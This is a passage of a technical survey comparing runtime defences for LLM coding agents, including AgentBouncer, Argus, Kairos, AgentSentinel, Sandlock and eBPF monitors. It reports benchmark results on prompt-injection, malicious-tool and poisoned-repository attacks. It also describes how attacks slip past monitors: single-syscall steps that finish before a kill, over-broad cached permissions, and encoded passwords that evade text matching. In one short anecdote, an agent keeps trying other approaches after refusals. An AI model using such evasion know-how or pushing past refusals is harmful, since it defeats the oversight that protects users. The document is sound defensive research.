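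Rules that a model writes can also fail to stop attacks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested a defence called Progent, in which the agent's model writes a policy for its own tool calls and updates it after each call. Across 15 open-weight models, Progent cut attack success from 16.66% to 4.85%, but at least one attack succeeded on 14 of the models. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%, so the policies were too loose in some places and too strict in others. In both model families compared by size, larger models let more attacks through. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to frontier models.

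ContractWarden has a person decide which operations to deny. Someone first lists the files and directories that need protection. A model can suggest a setting for each one, but a person must confirm it. The control software rejects a contract that omits a listed item, repeats one or includes an unlisted one.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs, which shows that the kernel enforces a contract correctly within the paths they tested. Protection also depends on people writing good contracts, because a file that nobody lists is unprotected. The researchers did no user study of how well people make these choices or how soon they tire of making them.

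A contract about files also can't define the scope of a task, because permission to change the project covers unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

**Argus** derives an agent's rights from what the user typed:

1. Argus reads the agent's messages to its model just before the agent encrypts them. It accepts text as the user's only if the same text arrived through an input channel that Argus monitors, such as the command line or terminal. Web pages and tool output don't arrive that way.
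2. A language model receives only the user's text. It lists the files and hosts that the text names and what the user wants done with each.
3. Ordinary code checks the list. It discards any file or host that doesn't appear word for word in the user's text, and any right to modify or delete that the model can't support with a quotation.
4. Argus adds some standard rights. The agent may read and change files in its working directory, delete files it created there, and connect to hosts on an administrator's list, such as the Python package registry.

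When a user asks for a summary of `~/docs/report.txt`, which is outside the working directory, the agent receives the right to read it. If an injected instruction then makes the agent try to delete the report, the hook finds no right to delete and holds the call. The daemon checks the path as the program wrote it, then checks it again after following any links. If neither check finds the right, a second language model judges whether the operation fits the task. Argus allows the operation only if that model reports a confidence of at least 0.7.

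This second model is important because users don't name most of what a task needs. Kashyap and colleagues limit its workload by sending it mainly operations that could expose sensitive data or change something outside the task. But if fixing a bug requires a download from an unlisted site, the model has to judge whether to allow it.

Argus also trusts everything the user enters. If the user pastes in a bug report that contains an attacker's instructions, the attacker's file names and hosts will pass the word-for-word check. Kashyap and colleagues exclude direct injection through the user's input from their threat model.

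CapLite, a system developed by Xu and colleagues, removes the model's judgement from decisions about which tool calls to allow. It allows a change only if the user's request states every recipient, object or destination affected, or if the user confirms the change. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without a defence. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model writes rules from the user's task and leaves unclear types of command for the user to approve.

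### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer combines a fixed profile with a language model that judges requests in the context of the task. It first converts each system call or web request into an *access request*, which contains the operation, its target and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then goes through four steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. **Exact cache.** If the model has already decided on the same request during this run, AgentBouncer reuses the decision.
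2. **Profile.** AgentBouncer looks for a matching rule in a list that applies to every task.
3. **Promotion cache.** It checks whether the model has already allowed this kind of access to everything in a directory that contains the target.
4. **Judge.** If nothing matches, the language model decides.

The default profile has 60 rules, all of which allow operations, such as running programs in `/bin`, reading shared libraries in `/lib` and stopping processes that the tool itself started. Users can add rules that deny access, and these override the profile's other rules. Joos and Pradel added none for their tests, to avoid tailoring the profile to the attacks.

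The judge receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the access request. It doesn't receive the output of earlier tools, where an attacker's text may appear. For web requests, it also receives the address and the contents, because AgentBouncer's proxy decrypts them.

The judge assesses whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should deny an unsafe request however necessary it seems, and allow a clearly safe one even if the need for it is unclear. For example, it can let the agent write a scratch file in `/tmp` to try out an idea. In less clear cases, the weaker the need, the clearer it must be that the request is safe. The judge's prompt describes these principles without giving a formula, and the judge returns a decision with a one-sentence reason.

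When the judge allows a request, it can extend the permission to a whole directory. In one run, a test wrote a file under `/tmp/pytest-of-user/pytest-0/`. The judge predicted more such files and allowed writes to the entire directory.

On ordinary tasks, the profile made 96.69% of decisions and the caches another 3.28%. The judge handled an average of 7.8 out of 28,167 requests per task, which kept the added time under a minute.

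### Results on 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 17 kinds of attack from RedCode-Exec, a collection of harmful code, and adapted some of them to do real damage to the agent's environment. Five variants of each gave 85 attack goals. The researchers paired every goal with a real bug-fixing task from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and delivered it in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks:

| Delivery | What the attacker does | Attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer |
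|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Adds a harmful command to the task description as a required set-up step | 12.94% |
| Malicious tool | Supplies a tool that does its advertised job and also runs harmful code | 7.06% |
| Poisoned environment | Puts a harmful script on the machine and adds an instruction to run it first | 15.29% |
| Poisoned repository | Plants code that runs when the agent tests or imports the project | 7.06% |

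An attack counted as successful if its harmful effect occurred. The overall success rate fell from 99.41% for an unsupervised agent to 10.59% with AgentBouncer. The agent still ran the attacker's code in 98.53% of cases, so the improvement came from denying the operations that code attempted.

The comparison with other defences shows how hard it is to stop attacks without also stopping the agent's work:

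| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack | Harmless tool calls that the defence caused to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | None |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard 4 on each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the judge | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

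The difference between 72.94% and 71.47% is about one task in 85, so AgentBouncer had no clear effect on the agent's success. AgentSpec checks tool calls against fixed rules, one of which blocked every command that invoked Python. That rule stopped many attacks but kept the agent from testing its own code.

AgentBouncer also worked with a different model. When Joos and Pradel used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.06% of tasks when not under attack.

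Without the judge, AgentBouncer denied everything the profile didn't allow. This stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from saving changes to the project. The agent still completed 8.24% of tasks, but only because the benchmark accepts a patch the agent hasn't applied to the repository.

This result doesn't show that a fixed profile has to be so restrictive. Any sensible fixed policy for a coding agent would let it write to the project, but Joos and Pradel left that decision to the judge. The agents Davidovich and colleagues tested had a writable workspace and lost at most 18.3 percentage points. A better test of the judge's value would compare it with a fixed profile that allows such writes, using the same 340 attacks.

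### Attacks that succeeded and harmless calls that failed

AgentBouncer failed to stop 36 attacks. Most of these did something that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one theft attempt, the judge allowed the program to read a security configuration file under three of the four delivery methods, but always blocked the upload of its contents. AgentBouncer stopped every attempt at 11 of the 17 kinds of attack.

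Some failures came from missing information. The judge is told that a program is trying to write to `~/.bashrc`, but not what it is trying to write. Five of the 20 attacks that tried to put malicious code there succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the judge the new content. Even then, the judge might miss code that does harm only after the agent's run has ended, for example when an automated build runs it.

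Two of the 36 failures occurred because AgentBouncer reused cached decisions. In one, the judge allowed a harmless search to read a file under `/sys`, where Linux exposes system settings, and extended the permission to all of `/sys`. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without triggering a new decision. That setting revealed only how much memory the machine reserves for crash recovery, but the same mistake in a directory with credentials could be serious.

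AgentBouncer also denied requests it should have allowed. Without an attack, 3.42% of harmless tool calls had at least one request wrongly denied, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because many programs have a fallback. During the attack tests, 78.95% of the false alarms involved `/etc/passwd`, the password file from the earlier `ls` example. The judge's prompt lists that file as sensitive, so a small change to the prompt or profile might prevent most of these false alarms.

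An attacker may also be able to influence the judge, because injected text can affect everything it reads: the task description, the tool call and the agent's reason for making it. Attacks that added text to the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks. Joos and Pradel note that most of these successes weren't clearly harmful, and that the judge still blocked a supposed "pre-check" from overwriting cloud credentials. But the injected text gave the agent reasons to run the harmful code, and they report no attacks written specifically to influence the judge, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than these results suggest.

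### Explaining a denial

AgentBouncer adds a summary of the judge's denials to the tool's output, so the agent can connect an error with the operation that caused it. ActPlane sends the agent the written reason for the rule it broke. Zheng and colleagues used 38 rules from their study of repositories to test how much such explanations help.

For each rule, a Codex agent wrote five *traces* (records of realistic coding work), two that followed the rule and three that broke it. This gave 190 traces in total. The researchers replayed each trace with a defence running and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether the outcome was correct, meaning that the agent complied after a violation, or that the defence didn't wrongly interfere with work that followed the rule.

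| Result | ActPlane with explanations | ActPlane without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes, out of 190 | 144 (75.8%) | 102 (53.7%) |
| Violations corrected, out of 114 | 86 | 27 |
| Wrongful interventions, out of 76 compliant traces | 18 | 1 |

Three defences that work on prompts or tool calls scored between 45.3% and 48.9%. The two versions of ActPlane detected nearly the same share of violations, 77.2% with explanations and 75.4% without. But after a detected violation, the agent complied 97.7% of the time with an explanation and only 31.4% without one.

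Explanations also made mistaken rules more disruptive. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. Only one wrongful intervention occurred without explanations. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why, but an agent may follow a clear instruction even when the rule behind it is wrong.

The test may overstate the value of explaining a *denial*. In the full set of 607 translated policies, 66% of the clauses only notify the agent, without blocking anything. Such a clause has no effect once its message is removed. If the 38 test rules had a similar mix, part of the gain came from comparing a message with no response at all.

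Two studies of tool-call defences found smaller benefits. In *MetaPermit* (2026), agents completed the user's task after a denial in 50% of cases when told which condition had failed, and in 32.5% when told only "Tool call denied". No attack succeeded with either message. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents corrected 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but this difference could be due to chance.

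Agents can waste a lot of work when a blocked operation returns an unexplained error. The agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested didn't know about the restrictions and saw only ordinary errors, such as a refused connection. They rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the restrictions, about 59% of the additional failures came from agents running out of time. In two tasks that the researchers examined in detail, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of programming tools from source.

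Users need explanations too. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user had authorised it to delete certain cache folders and files. The software blocked the deletion with only the message "blocked by policy" and offered no way to approve it. One user had to decompile the application to discover that a hidden saved setting was overriding the visible one.

An explanation is less useful when the agent is following an attacker's instructions, because it may help the agent find an approach the rule doesn't cover. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals, even with no attacker involved. Argus limits such attempts by counting the commands it kills and, by default, ending the session after ten.

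## Blocking an operation compared with reacting after it

Reacting after an operation prevents harm only if the reaction stops the process before the operation has had its effect. Some effects take minutes, which leaves plenty of time to react, but others are complete within a single system call.

### The timing condition

Measure time from the moment the kernel starts an operation. Let E be the time at which the harmful effect is complete, D the time a detector takes to recognise the operation as harmful, and K the further time it takes to stop the process. The full harm occurs when

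E ≤ D + K

With a blocking hook, the kernel doesn't start the operation until the hook returns a decision, so a slow decision delays the program but doesn't help the attacker. Neither approach helps if it never recognises the operation as an attack. The detector's D is then infinite, and the blocking hook lets the operation through.

In one of the attacks described earlier, a tool that claimed to check patches also deleted `/etc/gshadow`. If the deletion takes 0.1 milliseconds, D is 3.3 seconds (the average time AgentBouncer's language-model judge takes) and K is 0.1 seconds, the file will have been gone for more than three seconds when the process dies. A detector a thousand times faster would still finish about three milliseconds after the deletion.

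Moving the detector into the kernel removes nearly all of D, but K still lasts until the system call is about to return. In Haesbaert's tests, files therefore disappeared even though an eBPF program had sent the kill signal during the deletion. Similarly, a process killed while opening a new file still created an empty one, and a process killed while writing to a pipe still delivered its data.

Killing the process one step earlier isn't fully reliable either. Haesbaert tried to protect a file from changes by killing any program that opened it. The test program guessed the file descriptor the kernel would assign and had many threads write to it continuously. On Btrfs, after about a minute of repeated attempts, one thread wrote to the file after it was opened but before the kill. This didn't work on three other filesystems.

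**Uploading a file.** Suppose planted code uploads a 1 GB database at 10 MB per second, so E is 100 seconds. If the file has size S and leaves at rate r, the share that escapes before the kill is

min(1, r(D + K) / S)

With D + K at 3.4 seconds, the attacker receives 34 MB, or 3.4% of the database, so the detector prevents most of the theft. But in the same time the attacker could receive all of any file smaller than 34 MB, and a credentials file is usually a few hundred bytes. Even if the detector reacted within 10 milliseconds, the attacker would receive 100 KB.

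An attacker who knows this can choose operations with a short E. Joos and Pradel point out that an attacker can split a larger attack into steps that each need only one system call, so that every step takes effect before the defence reacts.

### What four monitoring products can block

Falco, Tracee, Tetragon and KubeArmor all use eBPF to monitor programs, mostly in containers. They are easy to confuse because all four are sold as runtime security, but only two of them can refuse an operation:

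| Product | Before the operation | After it has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Falco | Nothing | Raises an alert, which a separate program can act on |
| Tracee | Nothing | Reports events and suspicious patterns |
| Tetragon | Refuses it by overriding the result of a system call or security check | Can kill the process |
| KubeArmor | Refuses it inside the kernel | Can report it |

Falco Talon is a companion tool that reacts to Falco's alerts on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Its *Overview* says that the software is still in alpha and that it reacts "in milliseconds". According to Falco, its actions include terminating a pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes manages together) and labelling it as suspicious.

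Termination can take much longer than the reaction that triggers it. Douglas (2024) recommends Falco Talon partly because it can end a workload gracefully, by asking the program to stop before forcing it to. One example in the Falco Talon reference sets a grace period of five seconds. This gives a database time to save its work, but it can delay termination by up to five seconds, and hostile code can ignore the request and keep running during that time.

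According to its developer, Aqua Security, Tracee's events range from plain records of system activity to detections of suspicious behaviour. Rossi and colleagues group Tracee with Falco as tools that detect events and leave enforcement to programs outside the kernel, whereas Tetragon and KubeArmor can enforce rules within it. They note that all four products work from deny-lists, which don't cover system calls added to Linux later.

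Tetragon belongs in both columns of the table because it can block an operation or react after it, depending on how an administrator writes the policy. Its documentation gives the example of a program killed during a write, whose data may still reach the file, and advises combining the kill signal with an override. The sensitive-file example in Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* does this by killing the program and returning an error for the operation.

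### AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer on the same attacks

Joos and Pradel compared the two approaches on 340 attacks, using the same language model for both. AgentSentinel monitors system events during each tool call, asks the model whether they are safe, and kills the process responsible for an unsafe one. AgentBouncer waits for the model's judgment before letting the kernel act. Of the 340 attacks, 115 (33.82%) succeeded against AgentSentinel and 36 (10.59%) against AgentBouncer.

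Kashyap and colleagues class AgentSentinel as a system that prevents harmful actions, though they acknowledge that partial effects can get out before it stops an operation. The results support that reservation. Joos and Pradel report four ways in which AgentSentinel fell short:

| What went wrong | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The kill came after the full effect | 24 |
| The kill came after a partial effect | 37 |
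| The model judged a connection to the attacker safe | 32 of 100 network attacks |
| AgentSentinel had no event for killing an unrelated process | 16 of 20 such attacks |

Timing caused the failures in the first two rows. In a typical partial effect, a request carrying stolen data reached the attacker's server with its contents cut short. The failures in the other rows were unrelated to speed. AgentSentinel can't see the address or contents of a web request, so its model often had no evidence that a connection was malicious. AgentBouncer's proxy reveals both, and its judge wrongly approved only 2 of the same 100 attacks.

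How much of the gap is due to timing depends on whether the 37 partial effects are among the 115 successes, which Joos and Pradel don't make clear. They describe these attacks as blocked after a partial effect, which suggests that they didn't count them as successes. But their test for success includes a request arriving at the attacker's server, and the numbers fit better if the partial effects count. The four rows add up to 109, close to 115, but to only 72 without the partial effects, which would leave 43 successes unexplained.

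Now imagine a version of AgentSentinel that made exactly the same judgements but blocked operations until it had made them:

| | Partial effects not counted as successes | Partial effects counted |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that blocking would have prevented | 24 | 61 |
| Successes left | 91 (26.8%) | 54 (15.9%) |
| Share of the gap with AgentBouncer due to timing | 30% | 77% |

So timing explains between a third and three quarters of AgentBouncer's advantage, and better information and wider coverage explain most of the rest. The estimate is rough, because AgentBouncer's judge might have approved some of the same operations. The attack's delivery method also made a large difference, as the same 85 goals succeeded against AgentSentinel 16.47% of the time through prompt injection and 50.59% through a malicious tool. A deletion takes about as long either way, so this difference probably comes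 from what the model could recognise.

If AgentSentinel's model had been given the stolen data sent over those 32 connections, it would have detected the theft, but a short request would already have arrived. Better detection reduces the number of attacks with an infinite D, but it doesn't help with attacks whose E is a fraction of a millisecond.

Judging events late also caused 29 of AgentSentinel's 36 false alarms on harmless work. By the time its model evaluated an event, the agent had often moved on to another tool call, so the model compared the event with the wrong command.

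### Argus on the ORBIT benchmark

Argus combines both approaches. It holds operations that could affect something outside the agent's work, but lets file reads and new processes go ahead. If the agent reads a sensitive file that the user didn't name, a language model judges the read afterwards. Argus only logs the other reads and processes that its rules don't cover.

This division makes sense under the timing condition. Reading a credentials file usually does no damage until the contents leave the machine, so judging the read afterwards can still prevent harm. Sending, overwriting and deleting take effect at once, so they need to be judged before they run.

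Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on ORBIT, a benchmark they built in which agents run real shell commands. It has 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. In most of the attacks, the agent finds malicious instructions in a web page, file or search result while working on an ordinary task. Each successful attack leaves a trace, such as a marker file or a particular network request, and the benchmark checks for that trace without relying on Argus's alerts. An attack that Argus detected too late to stop therefore counts as a success. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

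| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 12 of 43 |

The attack figures leave out 15 scenarios in which the attacker first tries to disable Argus. Kashyap and colleagues give a lower figure for GPT-5.1 with Argus, 38.9%, because they include those scenarios, all of which Argus stopped. Their other overall figures exclude them. Excluding them for GPT-5.1 too gives 44.1% and lowers the average reduction across the four models from the published 28.6 percentage points to 27.3.

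Argus also has a monitor-only mode, which records its verdicts but never holds or kills anything. Testing attacks in that mode would show how much the holding contributes, but Kashyap and colleagues report no such results. They compare an agent with no defence to an agent with all of Argus, so the reduction includes the effect of killing offending processes and telling the agent that a command failed.

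The results for GPT-5.1 give some indication of where holding helps, because without Argus every attack in these eight groups succeeded:

| Group of 15 attacks | Aim | Successes with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Command execution | Run the attacker's commands | 0 |
| Build logs | Leak internal diagnostics | 0 |
| Disabling the monitor | Stop Argus, then attack | 0 |
| Credential theft | Disclose secrets | 4 |
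| File content | Gain unauthorised access to files | 8 |
| Web content | Send information out | 8 |
| Search results | Redirect information | 12 |
| User's own text | Change the task itself | 14 |

Some of the file-access attacks may have succeeded because Argus doesn't hold reads, so its judgement came too late. Late judgement is less likely to explain the web and search attacks, because Argus holds requests to unfamiliar addresses. If those attacks sent data over the network, Argus probably approved the request. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the weak results in all three groups to the operations' similarity to ordinary work. The last group is outside Argus's threat model, which treats user input as trusted.

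The six attacks in a ninth group probed Argus's rules for permitted connections. Three of them succeeded against GPT-5.1 both with and without Argus. Six attacks are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that attackers who know the policy may be able to get around it.

Blocking reduced the share of user tasks completed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across the four models. GLM-5.2 had by far the most false alarms, but its completion rate fell by only 0.8 points, because Argus kills the flagged command and the agent can try something else. The researchers also tested CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a program and checks each tool call against security policies. With GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 69 of the 126 attacks and Argus stopped 77, but the agent completed 77.0% of its tasks with CaMeL and 98.2% with Argus.

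### Capturing effects so they can be discarded

A third approach lets the program carry on and see its changes as if they had happened, but leaves the real files unchanged until someone approves the changes. In the timing condition, E moves from the moment the system call finishes to the moment of approval, which can be minutes later.

Sandlock, the agent sandbox described earlier, does this for files through *copy-on-write*:

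1. A command tries to change or delete a file. Sandlock's supervisor intercepts the system call and records the change in a separate directory.
2. When the command reads a file, the supervisor looks in that directory first and then among the originals. It merges the two when the command lists a folder.
3. When the command ends, Sandlock can commit the changes to the real files, discard them, or keep them apart for inspection.

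In a dry run, the user can preview the changes before they reach the real files. If an agent's clean-up script deletes the wrong folder, the originals are still there. Sandlock's dry run captures only file changes, though. If the same script uploads the folder first, discarding its changes won't undo the upload. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user commits, but Sandlock doesn't yet do so.

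*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Kairos, that does hold some requests. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that crosses the boundary. It can then release the effect, refuse it, or defer the decision while the agent keeps working. An operator's policy defines which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive and where that data may go. Kairos refuses anything a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as its destination, came from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else to a separate judge, which can be a language model or a person.

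Hempel and colleagues illustrate deferral with a *pre-commit hook*, a script that git runs automatically before each commit:

1. An agent setting up a repository reads a guide on the web that tells it to install such a script.
2. The policy can't vouch for the script, because its contents come from an untrusted source. Many honest guides ask for the same thing, so refusing would often break legitimate work. Kairos stores the file in a temporary layer and lets the agent continue.
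3. The agent makes a commit, which runs the script inside the virtual machine. The script tries to send the user's private key to the attacker.
4. The policy refuses to send the key. The judge now has clear evidence against the script and discards it.

A hook that had to decide at step 2 would have lacked this evidence. But the method depends on the script misbehaving before the task ends, because Kairos has to settle every deferred effect by then. A script that does nothing until the following week would give the judge no such evidence.

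What Kairos can hold depends on whether the agent needs an answer:

| Effect | What Kairos does while it decides | Can it be undone after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file in the working directory | Applies the change to a temporary copy | Not by Kairos |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply | No |
| Fetching a web page | Makes the agent wait, because the agent needs the real contents | No |
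| Replying to the user | Doesn't hold it | No |

A web page's address can contain stolen data, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow a fetch before the request leaves. The model's memory can't be rolled back either. If the judge refuses an effect, the agent may still have a reply in its conversation reporting that the effect took place. Kairos therefore notifies the agent of what it withheld.

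On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated applications such as banking, Kairos cut the success rate of 629 attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defence. Hempel and colleagues then tested a strict version that refused every effect the policy would have deferred. About the same number of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

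This is good evidence that refusing every doubtful operation loses too much work. It is weaker evidence for waiting, because the strict version removed the judge as well as the delay. A judge that decided immediately, like AgentBouncer's, might recover much of the lost work. The benchmark also represents tools as objects in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos to it through an adapter, and the attacks never tested the virtual machine or the temporary file layer.

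Postponing decisions also makes agents less likely to complete longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended work, an agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent in the benchmark's published results. Agents kept 90% of their usual success when they continued past one held effect, but only 62% when they continued past two or more. Later steps often need the real result of an earlier one rather than a stand-in reply.

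When an attacker repeatedly rewrote its instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Most of the danger came from tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the judge mistook the document's instructions for the user's own. Kairos also recognises sensitive data by matching text, so a model that deliberately encoded a password could get it past that check. Wang and Zheng warn about this whole approach, citing research in which attackers exploited the rollback itself.

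### Where detection does better

Detection is more likely to be fast enough when an attack has several steps spread over time. Suppose planted code reads a credentials file, waits ten minutes to avoid attention and then uploads it. A detector that flags the read after 3.4 seconds can stop the process more than nine minutes before the upload, so the attacker never receives the file's contents.

A later judgement can also draw on more evidence. Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer were single steps that didn't look clearly harmful. A reviewer can decide much more easily after seeing a configuration file read, compressed and then sent to an unknown server. Argus gives its language model this kind of history, including the sensitive files that the agent has already read. Argus can then hold the final step, and detecting the early steps makes that block more accurate.

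Investigators need records of what happened even when a hook blocks the attack. A refused connection shows where the program tried to connect, but not how the malicious code reached the machine or what else it changed. Falco Talon can copy a pod's logs elsewhere, or label the pod for someone to examine, without interrupting the work inside it. Falco's example labels a pod when someone opens a shell in one of its containers. That is a sensible warning on a web server, but a coding agent opens shells constantly, so a rule like this would need to distinguish the agent's processes from others.

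Detection breaks fewer tasks than blocking only if it stops at reporting, because a false alert wastes a few minutes of somebody's time but a false kill ends the whole command. AgentSentinel wrongly intervened in 2.48% of harmless tool calls, and all of those calls failed. That is about ten times the share that failed because of AgentBouncer. The agent completed 65 of 85 tasks with AgentSentinel and 62 with AgentBouncer, a difference too small to favour either.

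Reporting is also an easy way to test a rule before using it to block operations. The enforcing version of Tetragon's example file policy differs from the observing version only in an added action that kills the program and returns an error. An administrator can run the observing version during a few weeks of ordinary agent work, find the legitimate commands it flags, and correct the rule before it blocks them.

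## How much time the hooks add

A blocking hook makes a program wait for each decision, so the delay depends on how many operations a task performs and what makes the decisions. A kernel filter usually takes less than a microsecond, a language model takes seconds, and a person may take minutes. AgentBouncer, for example, makes about 28,000 decisions per task, but the eight or so from its language model cause more than half of the delay.

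### The cost model

The time a defence adds to a task is roughly

T = Σ nᵢcᵢ + n_s c_s + n_m c_m + n_p c_p

Here nᵢ is the number of operations of type i, such as opening a file or starting a program, and cᵢ is the time the hook adds to each one. The other terms cover operations that wait for a supervisor (s), a model (m) or a person (p). Setting up a sandbox counts as one more type of operation, done once per command or once per session. The true figure can be lower than T if waits overlap, for instance when one test waits for a decision while another keeps running.

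A model decision in AgentBouncer takes 3.3 seconds, as long as about 660,000 minimal round trips to a supervisor or 65 million checks by a seccomp filter. Avoiding model calls therefore saves far more time than speeding up the hook. With AgentBouncer's fixed profile and caches, the model makes 7.8 decisions per task. Joos and Pradel replayed AgentBouncer's logs and estimated that without the profile and caches, the model would have to make 28,164 decisions per task, which would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13.

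Waiting for a person's approval adds even more time. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls that can hold a risky call until someone approves it. The agent's software checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes, so even an instant approval would take about a second on average to reach the agent. The firewall's automatic check, which matches fixed patterns, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 tool calls. For an agent that makes 40 tool calls, these checks would add about a third of a second in total, and the delay would be much longer if even one call needed a person's approval.

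### Cost per system call

Rossi and colleagues compared several ways to intercept getpid, a system call that returns the calling process's ID number. The kernel does almost no work for this call, so nearly all the extra time comes from the interception. Without a hook, getpid took 166 nanoseconds. It took 198 to 487 nanoseconds with methods that stay in user space or in the kernel, and 2,658 to 12,019 nanoseconds with methods that hand control to a separate monitor or a signal handler.

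Yang and colleagues ran a similar test for nexpoline, the system that protects a hook inside the program's own process. They counted processor cycles, which the table converts to nanoseconds at the processor's speed of 2.8 GHz. All the figures are the time *added* to one call:

| Method | getpid, Threadripper 2950X (ns) | getpid, Core i7-1165G7 (ns) | open, Core i7-1165G7 (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
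| zpoline | 33 | not tested | not tested |
| LD_PRELOAD | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| seccomp filter | 51 | 24 | 81 |
| nexpoline with Syscall User Dispatch | not tested | 86 | 339 |
| nexpoline with seccomp | not tested | 88 | 410 |
| SysComb, when it can block | 321 | not tested | not tested |
| Syscall User Dispatch with a signal | 2,565 | 1,781 | 3,558 |
| seccomp user notification | 5,001 | not tested | not tested |
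| ptrace | 11,853 | 11,735 | 12,739 |

The Threadripper ran Linux 6.8 and the Core i7 ran Linux 5.9. The ptrace results are almost the same on both, at about 12 microseconds per call. SysComb also has a faster mode that adds 137 nanoseconds, but that mode uses an attachment point where SysComb can only log a forbidden call.

A hook takes longer when it has to check what a call refers to. Nexpoline adds about 90 nanoseconds to a getpid call but roughly four times as much to an open call, because it makes a second system call to check that the program isn't opening its own memory as a file. The 5-microsecond figure for user notification is a minimum, because it covers only pausing getpid and replying. A supervisor that handles openat also has to read the path from the program's memory and compare it with a policy.

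For ActPlane, which checks its rules inside the kernel, Zheng and colleagues measured five operations on a Core Ultra 9 285K running Linux 6.15. They repeated each operation at least 10,000 times on a single processor core. The table gives the time without a hook and the time ActPlane added, in microseconds, based on the medians of seven trials:

| Operation | Time without a hook | Added with 1 rule | Added with 32 rules | Added with 100 rules |
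|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 48.9 | 3.1 | 25.1 | 20.4 |
| exec | 248.3 | 15.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| open | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| write | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| connect | 0.6 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With 100 rules, opening a file takes 13.40 microseconds instead of 0.58, or 23 times as long. Exec takes 317 microseconds instead of 248, or 28% longer. The hooks therefore add about 13 microseconds to each open and 69 to each exec. The total delay depends on how many of each call a command makes, so a test run that opens hundreds of files and starts three programs will lose more time to the opens.

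ActPlane checks the path against its rules each time a program opens a file, so a policy with 100 rules adds about twice as much time per open as one with 32. Fork was slightly faster with 100 rules than with 32, which suggests that differences of a few microseconds in that row are due to chance.

### Start-up time and supervised messages

An agent's shell commands often finish quickly, so setting up a sandbox can take longer than running the command. Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo` on a laptop-class Ryzen 5 5500U with Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker, which starts the command in a container, took about 44 times as long.

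They also list approximate start-up times for other sandboxes:

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Time for 40 separate commands |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.2 s |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | 1.2 s |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms | 4 s |
| gVisor, a second kernel in user space | 200 ms | 8 s |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | 12 s |

Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough guides. The gVisor figure also leaves out the time gVisor adds to each system call. They write that this delay slows build tools but give no measurement, so a fair comparison would require running the same workload under gVisor and under the hooks in this section. The last column assumes that each command gets a new sandbox. A harness that keeps one container open for a whole session adds the start-up time only once.

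After start-up, the time Sandlock adds depends on whether the supervisor has to act. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with Sandlock's default static rules. Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

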